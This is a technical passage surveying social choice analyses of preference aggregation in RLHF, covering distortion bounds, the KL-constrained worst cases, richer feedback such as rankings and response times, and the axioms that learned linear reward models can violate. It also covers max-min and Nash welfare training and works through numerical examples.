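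Distortion is a ratio, so it depends on where zero utility is set. If every answer were worth at least 0.5 to everyone, the distortion of any rule would be at most 2. The worst cases require most people to get almost no utility from nearly every answer, which doesn't seem to describe a chatbot whose answers are mostly useful. The bounds are more useful for comparing rules than for predicting how much welfare a real system loses.

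### When the policy must stay near the reference model

The KL penalty makes RLHF's worst case much worse. Gölz and colleagues prove this with three answers, and the following numbers follow their construction with η = 6:

| | 99% of people | 1% of people | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1/6 | 0 | 0.165 |
| b | 0 | 1 | 0.010 |
| c | 1 | 0 | 0.990 |

Suppose c makes up 99.8 percent of the answers in the comparison data. Then a and b are almost always compared with c. Answer b wins 1.24 percent of these comparisons and a wins 1.16 percent, because the few people who love b choose it reliably. The fitted reward is therefore slightly higher for b than for a.

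This does no harm if the policy can give c. But if the reference model almost never gives c, and the policy has to stay so close to it that it can't make c common, the policy must mostly choose between a and b. Gölz and colleagues maximize reward under a cap on KL divergence, so even a tiny lead in reward is decisive. The policy gives b, and people get about a sixteenth of the utility they would get from a. In constructions like this one, the loss grows exponentially with η. If the pairs are not drawn independently, the loss has no limit even for a fixed η.

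The earlier guarantee for Nash learning holds for any reference model and any cap. Nash learning compares policies that all obey the same cap, so the result depends on direct comparisons between a and b, and a wins 72 percent of those.

The problem also concerns leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, which uses the same kind of fit and shows new and highly ranked models more often than others. Gölz and colleagues warn that if pairs are chosen this way, the top-ranked model could in principle be far less useful on average than another.

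*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited: RLHF Is a Decent Utilitarian Aligner* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more favorable conclusion. It traces the exponential loss to the mismatch between the comparison data and the reference model. Let B be an upper limit on the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's frequencies in the two. In a representative case, the distortion of RLHF with clipped rewards is roughly proportional to ηB. If the comparison data come from the reference model, the distortion is proportional to η, which is the best possible growth rate.

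The two results are compatible. Gölz and colleagues allow any mismatch and leave open what happens without one. In the example above, c makes up nearly all of the data and almost none of the reference model's output, so B is enormous. Oko and colleagues' analysis looks more relevant to standard RLHF, because developers usually collect comparisons of answers from the model they are training or a close relative. Developers who reuse comparisons of another model's answers have more reason to worry.

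The theorem in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* shows that RLHF's guarantee is within a constant factor of the best that any rule can give from such data. At η = 10, that best guarantee is only a fifth of the achievable utility. A lay summary of the paper claims more than the theorem supports when it describes the RLHF model as nearly as useful, on average, as the best possible one when there is no mismatch.

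### What richer data can distinguish

Comparing two crowds that choose among answers A, B and C shows what other kinds of data add. Everyone in the first crowd is indifferent. In the second, half of the people assign A, B and C rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and the other half assign 0, 1 and 2. In each crowd, all three answers have the same average reward, and every pairwise comparison splits 50–50.

| What the developer records | Indifferent crowd | Divided crowd |
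|---|---|---|
| Share choosing A over C | 50% | 50% |
| How often one person makes the same choice between A and C twice | 50% | 79% |
| Share picking B as the best of three | 33% | 24.5% |
| Share ranking A, B, C or C, B, A | 33% | 51% |
| Average time to choose between A and C (indifferent crowd = 1) | 1 | 0.76 |

The second row assumes that people answer the repeated question afresh rather than from memory. The last row assumes the response-time model discussed earlier, with everyone equally cautious. Each of the last four measurements is enough to tell the two crowds apart, but recovering average rewards in general requires more.

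### Two comparisons by the same person

*How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) shows that, for any fixed number d of repetitions of a comparison, two populations can produce exactly the same data even though their average utilities rank the answers in opposite orders. If p is a person's probability of choosing answer a, then d repetitions give the population averages of p, p² and so on up to pᵈ. The reward gap is the logarithm of p/(1 − p), which no finite combination of these powers reproduces, so more repetitions can narrow the uncertainty but not remove it.

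Comparing different pairs does better if people's preferences have enough structure. In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) assume that every answer has d known features and that each person's reward for an answer is a weighted sum of those features, with squared weights that add up to 1. Under these assumptions, one comparison per person is enough to find the answer with the highest average reward.

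The method draws a random direction q in feature space and shows someone two answers that differ in that direction. It records q if the person prefers the answer further along q, and zero otherwise. For a person with weights θ, the recorded values average to a known constant times θ, because the components of q perpendicular to θ cancel out. Averaging over many people therefore gives the same constant times their average weights, which determine every answer's average reward.

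This is compatible with the impossibility result of Shirali and colleagues because the weights are restricted. The restriction gives everyone's preferences the same overall strength, so someone who cares little about one feature must care more about another. Comparisons that trade one feature against the other show which one the person cares about more. If Ben cared ten times as much as Ann about everything, his choices in this model would be the same as if he cared only as much as she did, and the method would count the two of them equally. The restriction is thus another convention for comparing people, like giving everyone's rewards equal variance.

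One comparison per person still can't reveal inequality. If half of the people have weights θ and the other half have −θ, every pair splits evenly, whatever θ is, because a comparison measures the share of people on one side of a plane through the origin, and θ and −θ lie on opposite sides. Single comparisons therefore reveal only how the distribution differs between θ and −θ, which is described by functions that change sign between the two. Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per person identify the whole distribution of weights. Two choices by the same person reveal the average product of two sign-changing functions, and that product has the same sign at θ and −θ.

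Once developers know the distribution, they can maximize, for example, the average reward minus a penalty for its standard deviation. They could also identify the whole distribution by asking each person one graded question: whether they prefer one answer to another by more than some threshold. This works for almost every threshold.

The number of people needed for a given accuracy grows only polynomially with the number of features. Developers must also be able to produce pairs of answers that differ in any direction they choose, which is harder than finding enough people. For graded questions, they must also get the size of the difference right, and everyone must mean the same thing by a strong preference.

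### Choices and rankings of three or more answers

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis argue in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) that developers need ternary preferences, which come from people comparing three answers instead of two. An and Du trace this need to the limit described earlier, that pairwise choices alone can't separate groups whose preferences differ. A ranking of three answers helps for the same reason as two comparisons by the same person. Someone who ranks A, B, C first picks A and then picks B over C, so the ranking shows that the same person made both choices.

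Cherapanamjeri and colleagues study best-of-three choices, in which people name only their favorite. These choices contain less information than a full ranking, but they still show which answers appeal to the same people. In the divided crowd, B gets fewer than a third of the first choices because most people prefer one of the extremes. Halpern and colleagues note that the earlier result that such choices reveal correlations in the noise holds only under certain structural conditions.

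Full rankings don't always suffice either. Suppose a crowd consists of three groups, each of which follows its own Plackett-Luce model over three answers. The six possible rankings give five independent frequencies, but there are eight unknowns: two independent group shares and six reward gaps, two for each group. Many different mixtures therefore fit the same rankings equally well.

Zhao, Piech and Xia proved a more general result in 2016. Rankings of 2k − 1 or fewer answers can't identify every mixture of k Plackett-Luce groups, while rankings of four answers are enough for two groups. The average reward can then be calculated from the groups' shares and reward gaps. Data from many prompts can also make up for short rankings if the same weights explain a person's choices on every prompt.

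The original InstructGPT rankings contained information of this kind, but splitting them into anonymous pairs discarded it.

### Response times

Response times can identify the average reward gap even if each person makes only one anonymous choice. In the opening example, if everyone were equally cautious, people who prefer b by 6 would decide more than twice as fast as those who prefer a by 2, even though the two groups' choices look almost equally decisive.

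*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* turns this into an estimate. It scores each choice +1 or −1 depending on the answer, then multiplies the score by a weight that depends on how long the choice took. For very fast choices, the weight is close to the decision threshold divided by the time, so halving the time nearly doubles the weight. The paper proves that exactly one smooth weighting makes the expected weighted score equal to a person's reward gap, however large the gap. Averaging these scores over people then gives the average gap. The threshold can be estimated from how common very fast choices are.

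With unlimited data, the distortion falls to 1. This is consistent with the lower bound of Gölz and colleagues, which applies when only choices are observed. But the result requires everyone to have the same threshold. If the people who prefer b were less cautious, the method would wrongly treat their quick answers as evidence of strong preferences.

In simulations, the error kept shrinking as data accumulated, while the error of a Bradley-Terry fit leveled off. The improvement on real data was small. With 5,000 choices between earlier and later payments, the estimated average preferences had a cosine similarity of 0.998 with the target, where 1 means the same direction, compared with about 0.994 for the Bradley-Terry fit. The researchers had also computed the target from choices alone, by fitting each of 98 participants separately. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether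 response times measure strength of preference between chatbot answers. Preference data sets for language models don't yet include response times, although recording them would cost almost nothing.

### Consistency and sample efficiency

Developers who know which labels come from the same person still have to use that knowledge in training. Shirali and colleagues study this problem for direct alignment methods such as DPO.

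Their first method needs only pairs of labels by the same person. It approximates the share of choices that an answer wins from the mean m and variance v of people's reward gaps:

$$P \;\approx\; \sigma(m) + \tfrac12\,\sigma''(m)\,v$$

Ordinary DPO uses only the first term. Paired labels let us estimate the variance and include the second term, which works well when people differ moderately. If the gaps in the opening example were a quarter as large, a would win 44.6 percent of comparisons. The first term alone gives 42.6 percent, and both terms together give 44.3 percent. With the original gaps, the true share is 53 percent, but the first term alone gives 23 percent and both together overshoot to 97 percent.

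Their second method is consistent, meaning that with enough data it finds the policy with the highest average reward, subject to the KL penalty. It requires a label from every type of person on every comparison and uses only the comparisons on which all types agree. This works because each type's odds of choosing a over b are the exponential of its reward gap. Multiplying these odds gives the odds that all types choose a rather than all choosing b, so the logarithm of the product is the sum of the types' reward gaps.

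Suppose two types are equally common, and one prefers a by 2 while the other prefers b by 6. Both choose b 11.9 percent of the time, and both choose a 0.2 percent of the time. When they agree, the odds of b over a are therefore 54.6 to 1, and the logarithm of those odds is 4, exactly the difference between 6 and 2. But the method discards the other 88 percent of comparisons, where the types disagree. With ten nearly indifferent types, it would keep only about one comparison in 500.

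Shirali and colleagues prove that this waste is unavoidable for direct alignment, because no consistent loss function can use the comparisons on which types disagree. To use all the data and still find the best policy, developers must train a separate reward model for each type and average the rewards, which takes more training and storage.

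## Axioms a learned reward can break

The proof that a pooled fit ranks answers by Borda score assumes that training can set each answer's score separately. A real reward model must also score answers that nobody has compared, so it calculates all scores from the same parameters, and raising one score changes others too. Sharing parameters in this way can make the model break axioms, the basic conditions that social choice theorists expect an aggregation rule to meet.

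The simplest case is a linear reward model, which scores an answer y by a weighted sum of its d known features φ(y):

$$r_\theta(y) \;=\; \theta\cdot\phi(y) \;=\; \sum_{j=1}^{d}\theta_j\,\phi_j(y)$$

Developers can build such a model by removing a language model's last layer, freezing the remaining layers, and training only the weights θ applied to their output. Halpern and colleagues call this a convenient special case, since developers often train the features too.

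### An answer that everyone prefers gets the lower score

Suppose four answers have these features:

| Answer | Detail | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| E | 70 | 0 |
| F | 60 | 30 |
| G | 10 | 90 |
| H | 11 | 91 |

Three quarters of labelers care only about detail and rank the answers E, F, H, G. The rest care only about warmth and rank them H, G, F, E. H is better than G on both features, so everyone prefers H to G. If every pair is compared equally often, a model that fits a separate, unconstrained score to each answer puts H above G, because H has the higher Borda score.

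The best linear Bradley-Terry fit has a weight of about 0.0038 per point of detail and −0.0123 per point of warmth, so H scores 0.0085 lower than G. This happens because the detailed answers in this data set are also the cold ones, so a majority that likes detail would make much the same choices as one that dislikes warmth. The fitted weights reflect a dislike of warmth that nobody has. The comparison between G and H does little to correct this, because the two differ by only one point on each feature and changing the weights barely changes the prediction for that pair. The predicted share preferring H is 49.8 percent, while the actual share is 100 percent.

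A gap of 0.0085 is harmless, but the reward model uses the same weights for new answers. Suppose an answer J has 80 points for detail and 80 for warmth. Everyone prefers J to E, but the reward model scores E 0.95 higher. With β = 0.2 and a reference model that produces J and E equally often, the trained policy produces E 99 percent of the time.

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* proves that such cases exist for the Bradley-Terry loss and for many others. The theorem covers every convex loss that can go below its value for a tie, provided the loss is either strictly convex or never falls as the rejected answer's score rises relative to the chosen one's. The failure can occur even if every labeler supplies a full ranking. The proof uses three answers and a near-copy of each. One group of voters in the proof has the wrong weights, but the error is easy to fix.

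Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, reduced the construction to four answers, and the example above follows their pattern. When labelers disagree, large weights make some of their choices very improbable, so the weights can't grow without limit. Hollender and Kraiczy liken this limited size to a budget. Large or common feature differences have the most influence on how the fit uses the budget, so it can rank a pair against the labelers' unanimous preference if the two answers differ only slightly in their features.

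Perfect unanimity is unlikely among many labelers, as Halpern and colleagues acknowledge. They study it because it is the strongest consensus data can contain, and every standard voting rule respects it. Unanimity is more likely when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, the case Hollender and Kraiczy have in mind. A violation would then mean that the reward model scores one answer above another that is both more helpful and less harmful.

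The example also violates pairwise majority consistency. If a single ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and the reward model can produce that ranking, this axiom requires the fitted reward to produce it. Here the majority ranking is E, F, H, G, and a model with a positive weight on detail and none on warmth would produce it. The fitted reward instead gives E, F, G, H. Free scores don't guarantee this axiom either, because Borda's rule can overrule a majority.

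### Majority labels and leximax Copeland

Training on majority labels fixes the second problem. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* proves that a linear model trained this way satisfies pairwise majority consistency for almost any nondecreasing loss. But it also proves that every linear rule using only the direction of each majority violates unanimity for some population. The proof constructs majorities that form a consistent ranking which no linear reward can produce, so any linear rule must get some pair wrong. Because a rule that uses only majority directions treats a 51 percent majority the same as a unanimous one, the pair it gets wrong may be one on which everyone agrees.

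The remedy is to record which pairs are unanimous. The method, called leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, first computes each answer's Copeland score, the number of other answers it beats by majority. It then fills the ranking from the top. At each position, it considers the answers that some linear reward can place there while keeping the positions already filled and respecting every unanimous preference, and picks the one with the highest Copeland score. In the example, this gives the majority ranking.

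The method satisfies both axioms. It also puts an answer first whenever more than half of labelers rank it first, and moving the winner up in someone's ranking never makes it lose. It lacks separability, which requires that if two groups of labelers separately produce the same group ranking, the combined group produces it too. A linear version of Kemeny's rule, which picks the ranking that disagrees with the fewest pairwise votes, is separable but violates unanimity.

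The method takes a lot of computation. Each test of whether an answer fits a position requires solving a linear program (an optimization problem with linear constraints), and 2,000 answers could require about two million tests. The method also needs at least one linear reward that respects every unanimous preference, which is certain to exist only if some labeler's own ranking is linear in the features.

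Unanimity is also hard to establish from a sample. If 1 percent of people disagree with the rest about a pair, twenty randomly chosen people will all give the same label 82 percent of the time. And the method determines only the order of the answers, not the gaps between their rewards.

### Richer models and more balanced data

Hollender and Kraiczy show that a more flexible reward model can still fail in these ways, even if each labeler's own preferences stay linear. For polynomial rewards of any fixed degree k, they construct a case with k(k + 1) + 2 answers that violates both axioms. This takes 8 answers for quadratic rewards and 112 for degree 10. They prove a similar result about unanimity for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, if the network's parameters must stay within a suitable bound. They conjecture that this result extends to deeper networks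 and to transformers, the architecture of current language models.

These theorems show that a learned reward isn't guaranteed to satisfy the axioms, but they don't show that it is likely to break them. The proofs use examples in which every answer sits at a carefully chosen point, and more flexible models require examples with more answers.

Changing the data helps more. Each comparison between two answers corresponds to the difference between their feature lists, which has a direction and a length. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that a linear fit respects unanimity if these differences cover all directions equally and have the same length, and at least two labelers weigh the features differently. The result holds for Bradley-Terry and many other convex losses.

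With such balanced data, a labeler's loss depends only on the size of the fitted weights and on the angle between them and the labeler's own weights. If the fit gets a unanimous preference wrong, tilting its weights toward that preference brings them closer to every labeler's weights and lowers everyone's loss, so the original weights weren't the best fit. The guarantee also covers pairs that never appeared in training, such as J and E.

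Both conditions matter, because unanimity can fail when the directions are evenly spread but the lengths vary. Developers can easily make the lengths equal by rescaling each difference, but covering the directions evenly is much harder. They would need comparisons that trade off every combination of features, and language models may rarely write responses that present some of those trade-offs.

Pairwise majority consistency still fails with balanced data, but Hollender and Kraiczy question whether it is desirable there. If two groups have different weights, the axiom requires the reward to follow the larger group completely, so it switches from one group to the other when the first group's share falls from 51 to 49 percent. A compromise between the two may be better.

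### A linear program and its measured violations

Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, ask how far a reward must depart from linearity to satisfy the axioms. They add a separate correction s to each answer's linear reward and look for the smallest total correction. If the majorities form cycles, the method drops enough majority preferences to break them, but never a unanimous one. For each remaining preference of a over b, the corrected reward must favor a by at least a small margin c:

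$$\theta\cdot\big(\phi(a)-\phi(b)\big) + s_a - s_b \;\ge\; c$$

A solution always exists, and a single linear program finds it. The corrections belong to particular answers, however, so they are useless for new ones, and a developer can deploy only the linear part. A second version of the program therefore also penalizes the linear part for each preference it fails to satisfy by itself:

$$\min_{\theta,\,s}\;\; \sum_a |s_a| \;+\; \lambda \sum_{(a,b)} \max\big(0,\; c-\theta\cdot(\phi(a)-\phi(b))\big)$$

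Every weight must lie between −1 and 1. A larger λ puts more emphasis on making the linear part right.

The team tested this on data from an experiment in which each member of a five-person group ranked four AI-written statements on a topic under deliberation. A small language model turned each statement into 768 features, which some tests compressed into fewer. The table shows how often the linear reward reversed a group's preference. "Majority" means pairs on which most but not all of the five agreed.

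| Topics | Features | Unanimous, Bradley-Terry | Unanimous, linear program | Majority, Bradley-Terry | Majority, linear program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 14.9% | 13.7% | 36.5% | 32.5% |
| 100 | 100 | 5.7% | 5.9% | 29.0% | 17.3% |
| 500 | 150 | 8.3% | 9.3% | 31.4% | 28.2% |
| 500 | 768 | 2.2% | 0.4% | 22.7% | 1.7% |

With all 768 features, the linear program did far better than Bradley-Terry on both measures. With fewer features, its advantage shrank, and the linear program sometimes reversed more unanimous preferences than Bradley-Terry did.

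The comparison favors the linear program. Nasipuri and colleagues counted violations on the same rankings they used for fitting. The 500 topics contain only 1,500 independent reward gaps, three per topic, so 768 weights can memorize many of them. The results don't show which method ranks new answers better, and ranking new answers is the reason to use a linear reward. The Bradley-Terry fits also stopped after at most 100 steps and may not have reached their optimum. Some of their majority violations would probably remain even if each answer's score could be set freely.

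Learned rewards reversed 2 to 15 percent of unanimous preferences, which suggests that the failure also occurs outside specially constructed examples. However, "unanimous" here means only that five people agreed, and the features came from a frozen model. There seem to be no comparable measurements for full reward models, where training also changes the features.

### Near-duplicate answers

Another axiom requires that adding near-copies of an answer not affect the outcome. The pooled fit is sensitive to such copies even when labelers compare only two answers at a time, because Borda scores depend on which answers are in the sample.

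*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* defines robustness to approximate clones for reward learning. Choose any tolerance δ. There must be a distance ε such that adding an answer within ε of an existing one has two results:

- The new answer and the existing one get rewards within δ of each other.
- No existing answer's reward changes by more than δ.

The definition assumes that the data show the true share of people who prefer each answer, because otherwise a new copy could add information. It is stricter than the classical condition for elections, which requires only that copies don't affect who wins.

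The standard fit fails this test even for exact copies. In the proof's example, 64 percent of choices favor a over b, 64 percent favor b over c, and 55 percent favor c over a. The average shares are 0.53 for a, 0.50 for b and 0.47 for c, so a comes first. Adding a copy of c makes b's large lead over c count twice, along with a's small loss to c. This raises b to 0.54 and lowers a to 0.51, so b comes first although nobody's preferences have changed.

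The proposed remedy gives less weight to answers in crowded regions. It assigns each point in the space of all possible answers to the nearest answer in the data. The weight w(y) is the share of the space assigned to y, and the remedy multiplies the loss for each comparison by the weights of both answers. An answer and its exact copy split one region, so together they have the same weight as the original had alone.

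For example, let the answer space be a square with sides of length 1 and the data contain answers at three of its corners. Adding a fourth answer close to one of them changes the weights as follows:

| Position | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.375 | 0.340 |
| (1, 0) | 0.250 | 0.240 |
| (1, 1) | 0.375 | 0.025 |
| (0.9, 1) | – | 0.395 |

The two neighbors have a combined weight of 0.42, slightly more than the original 0.375, and the difference disappears as they move closer together. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* proves that the weighted fit is robust if nobody's reward changes too quickly with distance. The weighted fit still ranks answers by Borda score, but with opponents drawn evenly from the answer space instead of from the language model's output. It therefore addresses the complaint that a group's choice between two answers can depend on how often a model wrote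 a third.

The learned reward now depends on geometry instead. Halpern and colleagues note that developers must choose the features, the distance measure and the space of possible answers, and that the guarantee holds only relative to those choices. Two medical answers that differ by one digit in a dose may lie very close together even though people value them very differently. A strange answer far from all the others gets a large weight because it has a whole region to itself, even if no sensible model would write anything else in that region.

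A small case study used GPT-4o mini to write descriptions of Paris and to play three types of labeler, who differed in how much they cared about food, art and romance. When the researchers added near-copies to the data, the topic with the highest average score under the standard fit changed from romance to art. The weighted fit's scores stayed roughly the same. The study shows that near-copies can change a trained neural network's scores, but the researchers added them deliberately and say the study doesn't show how common the problem is.

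### Merged answers and preferences that no score can fit

Clone robustness calls for treating similar answers alike, but a reward model whose features merge answers that people distinguish can't predict their choices. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* separates this problem from the problem of majority cycles. It measures a model by its excess loss, the amount by which its average loss exceeds that of a perfect predictor of the pooled choice shares P. Let P̃ be the average share over all pairs that look the same to the model. Then

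$$\text{excess loss} \;=\; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,\tilde P)\big] \;+\; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\tilde P\,\|\,\sigma(\Delta r))\big]$$

where Δr is the reward gap between the two answers. The first term, called the embedding loss, comes from merging answers that people treat differently. The other, the agreement cost, comes from the mismatch between the remaining shares and the fitted scores.

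In the paper's example, three answers have features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Two thirds of choices favor the first over the second, the second over the third, and the third over the first. A model that uses only the first feature can't distinguish the first answer from the third. Averaging over those two answers makes every pair evenly split, which equal scores fit perfectly, so all the loss comes from merging them. A model that uses both features can distinguish all three answers, but its best scores are again equal, and all the loss comes from the cycle, which no set of scores can reproduce. The total loss is 0.038 in both cases.

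Adding features can therefore lower the embedding loss while raising the agreement cost. The paper reports this pattern in synthetic data and in people's preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot dialogues, with the total of the two often lowest at an intermediate number of features. It concludes that richer features can make a reward model worse.

However, if the score can be any function of the features, adding a feature can't raise the lowest achievable loss on the full data, because the model can ignore that feature. If the loss is lowest at an intermediate number of features, there must be another cause, such as training that stops before reaching the best fit. With limited data, extra features can also lead to overfitting, which is a different problem from majority cycles.

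A high agreement cost also doesn't prove that a cycle caused it. In the example with detail and warmth, the features distinguish all four answers, so the entire excess loss counts as agreement cost. The majorities form no cycle, and free scores would put H above G, but the linear formula prevents the model from doing so.

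## Training a policy on a chosen welfare function

As an explicit alternative to a pooled fit, developers can estimate a reward for each person or group, combine these rewards using a social welfare function they choose, and train one policy on the result. This requires data that record who made each choice and a convention for comparing one person's rewards with another's.

### Estimating rewards from few comparisons

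A single labeler rarely makes enough comparisons to train a reward model. Park and colleagues get around this by letting people share most of the model. One network ψ turns each prompt and answer into k numbers, and each person i has a short vector θ_i of k weights for those numbers:

$$r_i(x,y) \;=\; \theta_i\cdot\psi(x,y)$$

Training fits the network and all the vectors together to make everyone's recorded choices as probable as possible. The network learns from all labelers' data, while each person's data only have to determine k weights.

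Suppose a language model supplies 4,096 features, ψ compresses them linearly to 10, and there are 1,000 labelers. The compression has 40,960 parameters, and the personal vectors have 10,000 in total. Giving each labeler a separate linear reward on all 4,096 features would take about 4.1 million parameters. A new labeler adds 10 parameters, since ψ can stay fixed.

Both Park and colleagues and Zhong and colleagues, who use the linear version, assume that people's vectors are diverse, which in effect means that each of the k dimensions matters to a sizable share of people. If only three of 1,000 labelers care about some feature of answers, the data contain little evidence that it matters, and ψ may leave it out. The method is therefore least reliable for small groups with unusual concerns, which also have the most to lose from a pooled fit.

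A developer can also sort people into K clusters and fit one reward model per cluster. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) does this with an expectation-maximization algorithm. The algorithm assigns each labeler to the reward model that best predicts their choices, refits each model to its assigned labelers, and repeats until the assignments stop changing.

Using more clusters reduces bias but increases variance. Suppose 100 labelers make 50 comparisons each. A single cluster has all 5,000 comparisons, but its reward doesn't reflect any differences between labelers. Giving each labeler their own cluster preserves those differences, but each reward is very noisy because it is fit to only 50 comparisons. Four clusters of equal size have 1,250 comparisons each and lose only the differences within a cluster. Each cluster's reward is still fit to pooled comparisons, so the hidden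 voting rule still applies to disagreements among its members.

Park and colleagues prove a bound with both effects, but the error shrinks only with the fourth root of the number of comparisons per person. Halving the error takes 16 times as many comparisons per person, compared with four times as many for personal vectors. The rate is slower mainly because the proof has to cover every possible assignment of people to clusters.

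They tested both approaches on a public data set, using the comparisons its five most active workers made between summaries of Reddit posts. With Llama 3 8B, a small open language model, personal vectors and a two-cluster version both predicted held-out choices significantly better than one pooled reward model. The upper layers of the language model had to be trained too, because personal vectors on top of a fully frozen model did worse. But each worker had contributed 5,373 training comparisons, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works when people supply only a few.

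### Pessimism and the guarantees

Developers usually train on a fixed data set, which covers some answers much better than others. Suppose the data put the reward of answer A between 0.9 and 1.1 and that of answer B between 0.5 and 2.1. The midpoints are 1.0 and 1.3, so training on best estimates favors B. But when there are many answers, the highest estimates are often too high by chance. A pessimistic method compares the lower ends, 0.9 and 0.5, and picks A. If developers could collect more data, they could test B instead.

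Zhong and colleagues apply this to several parties (people or groups with lasting preferences) at once. They build a range of plausible rewards for each party and judge every policy by its welfare under the least favorable combination of those rewards.

Pessimism can distort the max-min function. Suppose a policy gives two groups an estimated reward of 2 each, with margins of error of 0.2 and 1. The lower bounds are 1.8 and 1, so the method favors the second group as the worse off, even though the groups differ only in how much data they supplied.

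Both teams bound the gap between the welfare of the trained policy and that of the best one. Let N be the number of people or parties, n the number of comparisons each one makes, and δ the probability that the bound fails. Leaving out constants and a regularization term, the guarantee of Park and colleagues is

$$\text{gap}\;\lesssim\; C\,\sqrt{\frac{k\,\log(N\mathcal{N}/\delta)}{N\,n}+\frac{k+\log(N/\delta)}{n}}$$

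Here 𝒩 measures the variety of rewards that the model can represent, and C measures how poorly the data cover the answers that the best policy would give. The first fraction is the error from learning the shared network from all N × n comparisons. The second is the error from learning one person's vector from that person's n comparisons.

Zhong and colleagues work with d fixed features and a linear compression to k numbers. In the same notation, they prove

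$$\text{gap}\;\lesssim\; C\,\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(k^2+\frac{d\,k^2\log d}{N}+\log\frac{N}{\delta}\right)}$$

The bound has the same form for the sum, the Nash product and the minimum, so the choice between them hardly affects how much data the theory requires. For the Nash product, the bound also implies that the policy is nearly Pareto efficient, meaning no other policy could help one party much without hurting someone else. Both teams prove that no method can guarantee a gap smaller than about C√(k/n), so recruiting more labelers can't make up for too few comparisons from each.

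These guarantees rest on strong assumptions:

- **Form of the rewards:** Everyone's true reward must fit the shared model, and a known formula must turn reward gaps into choice probabilities.
- **Coverage:** The comparisons must include answers like those the best policy would give. Otherwise C is very large and the bound means little.
- **Zero points:** Except for the sum, both guarantees hold only for a fixed choice of zero points.
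- **Parties:** Zhong and colleagues assume that developers know which party made each comparison and that nobody misreports.

Zhong and colleagues also require each party to supply many more comparisons than there are features, so 4,096 features would require far more than 4,096 comparisons per party. That may be feasible for a large group of users but hardly for one person, so the theorem doesn't cover the sparse individual data that make a shared representation attractive. The constants can also be large. Park and colleagues' constants include a factor of about 57 if rewards range from −2 to 2, and about 22,000 if they range from −5 to 5, because it is hard to infer the size of a reward gap from nearly certain choices.

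Zhong and colleagues tested their method in a simulation with 24 parties, three prompts and nine answers. The parties formed three clusters, and each supplied between 150 and 6,000 comparisons. At every sample size, their method came closer to the best Nash welfare than fitting each party separately did. Two pooled fits stayed far from the best Nash welfare however much data they had, even with every party weighted equally. The simulated parties satisfied the theorem's assumptions by design, and the team trained no language model.

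They also propose a method for parties whose preferences no reward can represent. It averages the parties' preferences for each pair of answers, then looks for the same kind of policy as Nash learning. The error bound grows in proportion to the number of possible answers, so the bound is of little use for free text.

### Fair answers or a fair policy

Developers can apply a welfare function to each answer or to the whole policy. Park and colleagues combine everyone's rewards for each answer into one score and then maximize the expected score. Zhong and colleagues combine each party's expected reward under the policy. The two approaches are equivalent when the welfare function is a sum, because the expected sum equals the sum of the expectations, but they can give different policies when it is the max-min function.

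Suppose Ann values answer A at 4 and answer B at 0, while Ben values them at 1 and 3.

| Policy | Ann's expected reward | Ben's expected reward | Expected value of the lower reward | Lower expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always B | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Each half the time | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |

Max-min gives A a score of 1 and B a score of 0 when it is applied to individual answers, so the best policy always gives A. If max-min is instead applied to each person's expected reward under the policy, the best policy gives each answer half the time, which doubles Ben's expected reward compared with always giving A.

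Economists call welfare ex post when it is applied to outcomes and ex ante when it is applied to expected outcomes. *When to Ask a Question* (2026), a study of when a chatbot should ask the user for clarification, uses the ex post version.

The difference matters for an example that Zhong and colleagues use to motivate their method. Half of the population values three answers at 1, 1/2 and 0, and the other half values them at 0, 1/2 and 1. Their Nash and max-min functions apply to expected rewards, so tossing a coin between the two extreme answers scores as well as the middle answer, because both give each side 1/2. They say that the functions pick the middle answer as a compromise, but it is the only best choice only because they restrict this part of their analysis to policies that always give the same answer to the same prompt.

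Their expected rewards also average over prompts, so good answers to one question can make up for bad answers to another. *APPA* (2026), which trains on rewards from several groups, similarly evaluates its models by averaging each group's score over all test questions and reporting the lowest average. A group could do well on this measure and still get terrible answers to a few questions that matter a lot to it.

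A mixed policy is easy to defend when people differ only about style. For medical advice, applying the welfare function to each answer looks safer, because a user who gets a dangerous answer isn't helped by the good answers the policy gives to others.

### MaxMin-RLHF

Chakraborty and colleagues apply the max-min function to each group's expected reward, with the usual KL penalty:

$$\max_\pi\;\min_u\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r_u(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

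Before each update, the algorithm finds the group u with the lowest expected reward under the current policy, then trains the policy a little on that group's reward. In the example with Ann and Ben, training on Ben's reward makes B more common until Ann is worse off, and then training switches to her reward. Near the even mix, about a third of simple gradient updates would go to Ann and two thirds to Ben, because a given shift toward A raises her expected reward twice as much as it lowers his.

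The paper motivates this with what it calls an impossibility result. Its theorem gives a lower bound on how much reward a group loses when developers train on a pooled reward instead of that group's own. The bound grows as the group's choices differ more from other people's and as its share of the data shrinks. (The formula seems to lack a square. The proof squares the difference between the pooled and group rewards, which would make the bound smaller.)

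The theorem is weaker than its name suggests. It compares the pooled policy with one tailored to a single group. When groups want different things, no shared policy, including the max-min policy, can match every tailored one. The theorem shows that disagreement causes some loss, but not that max-min distributes the loss better.

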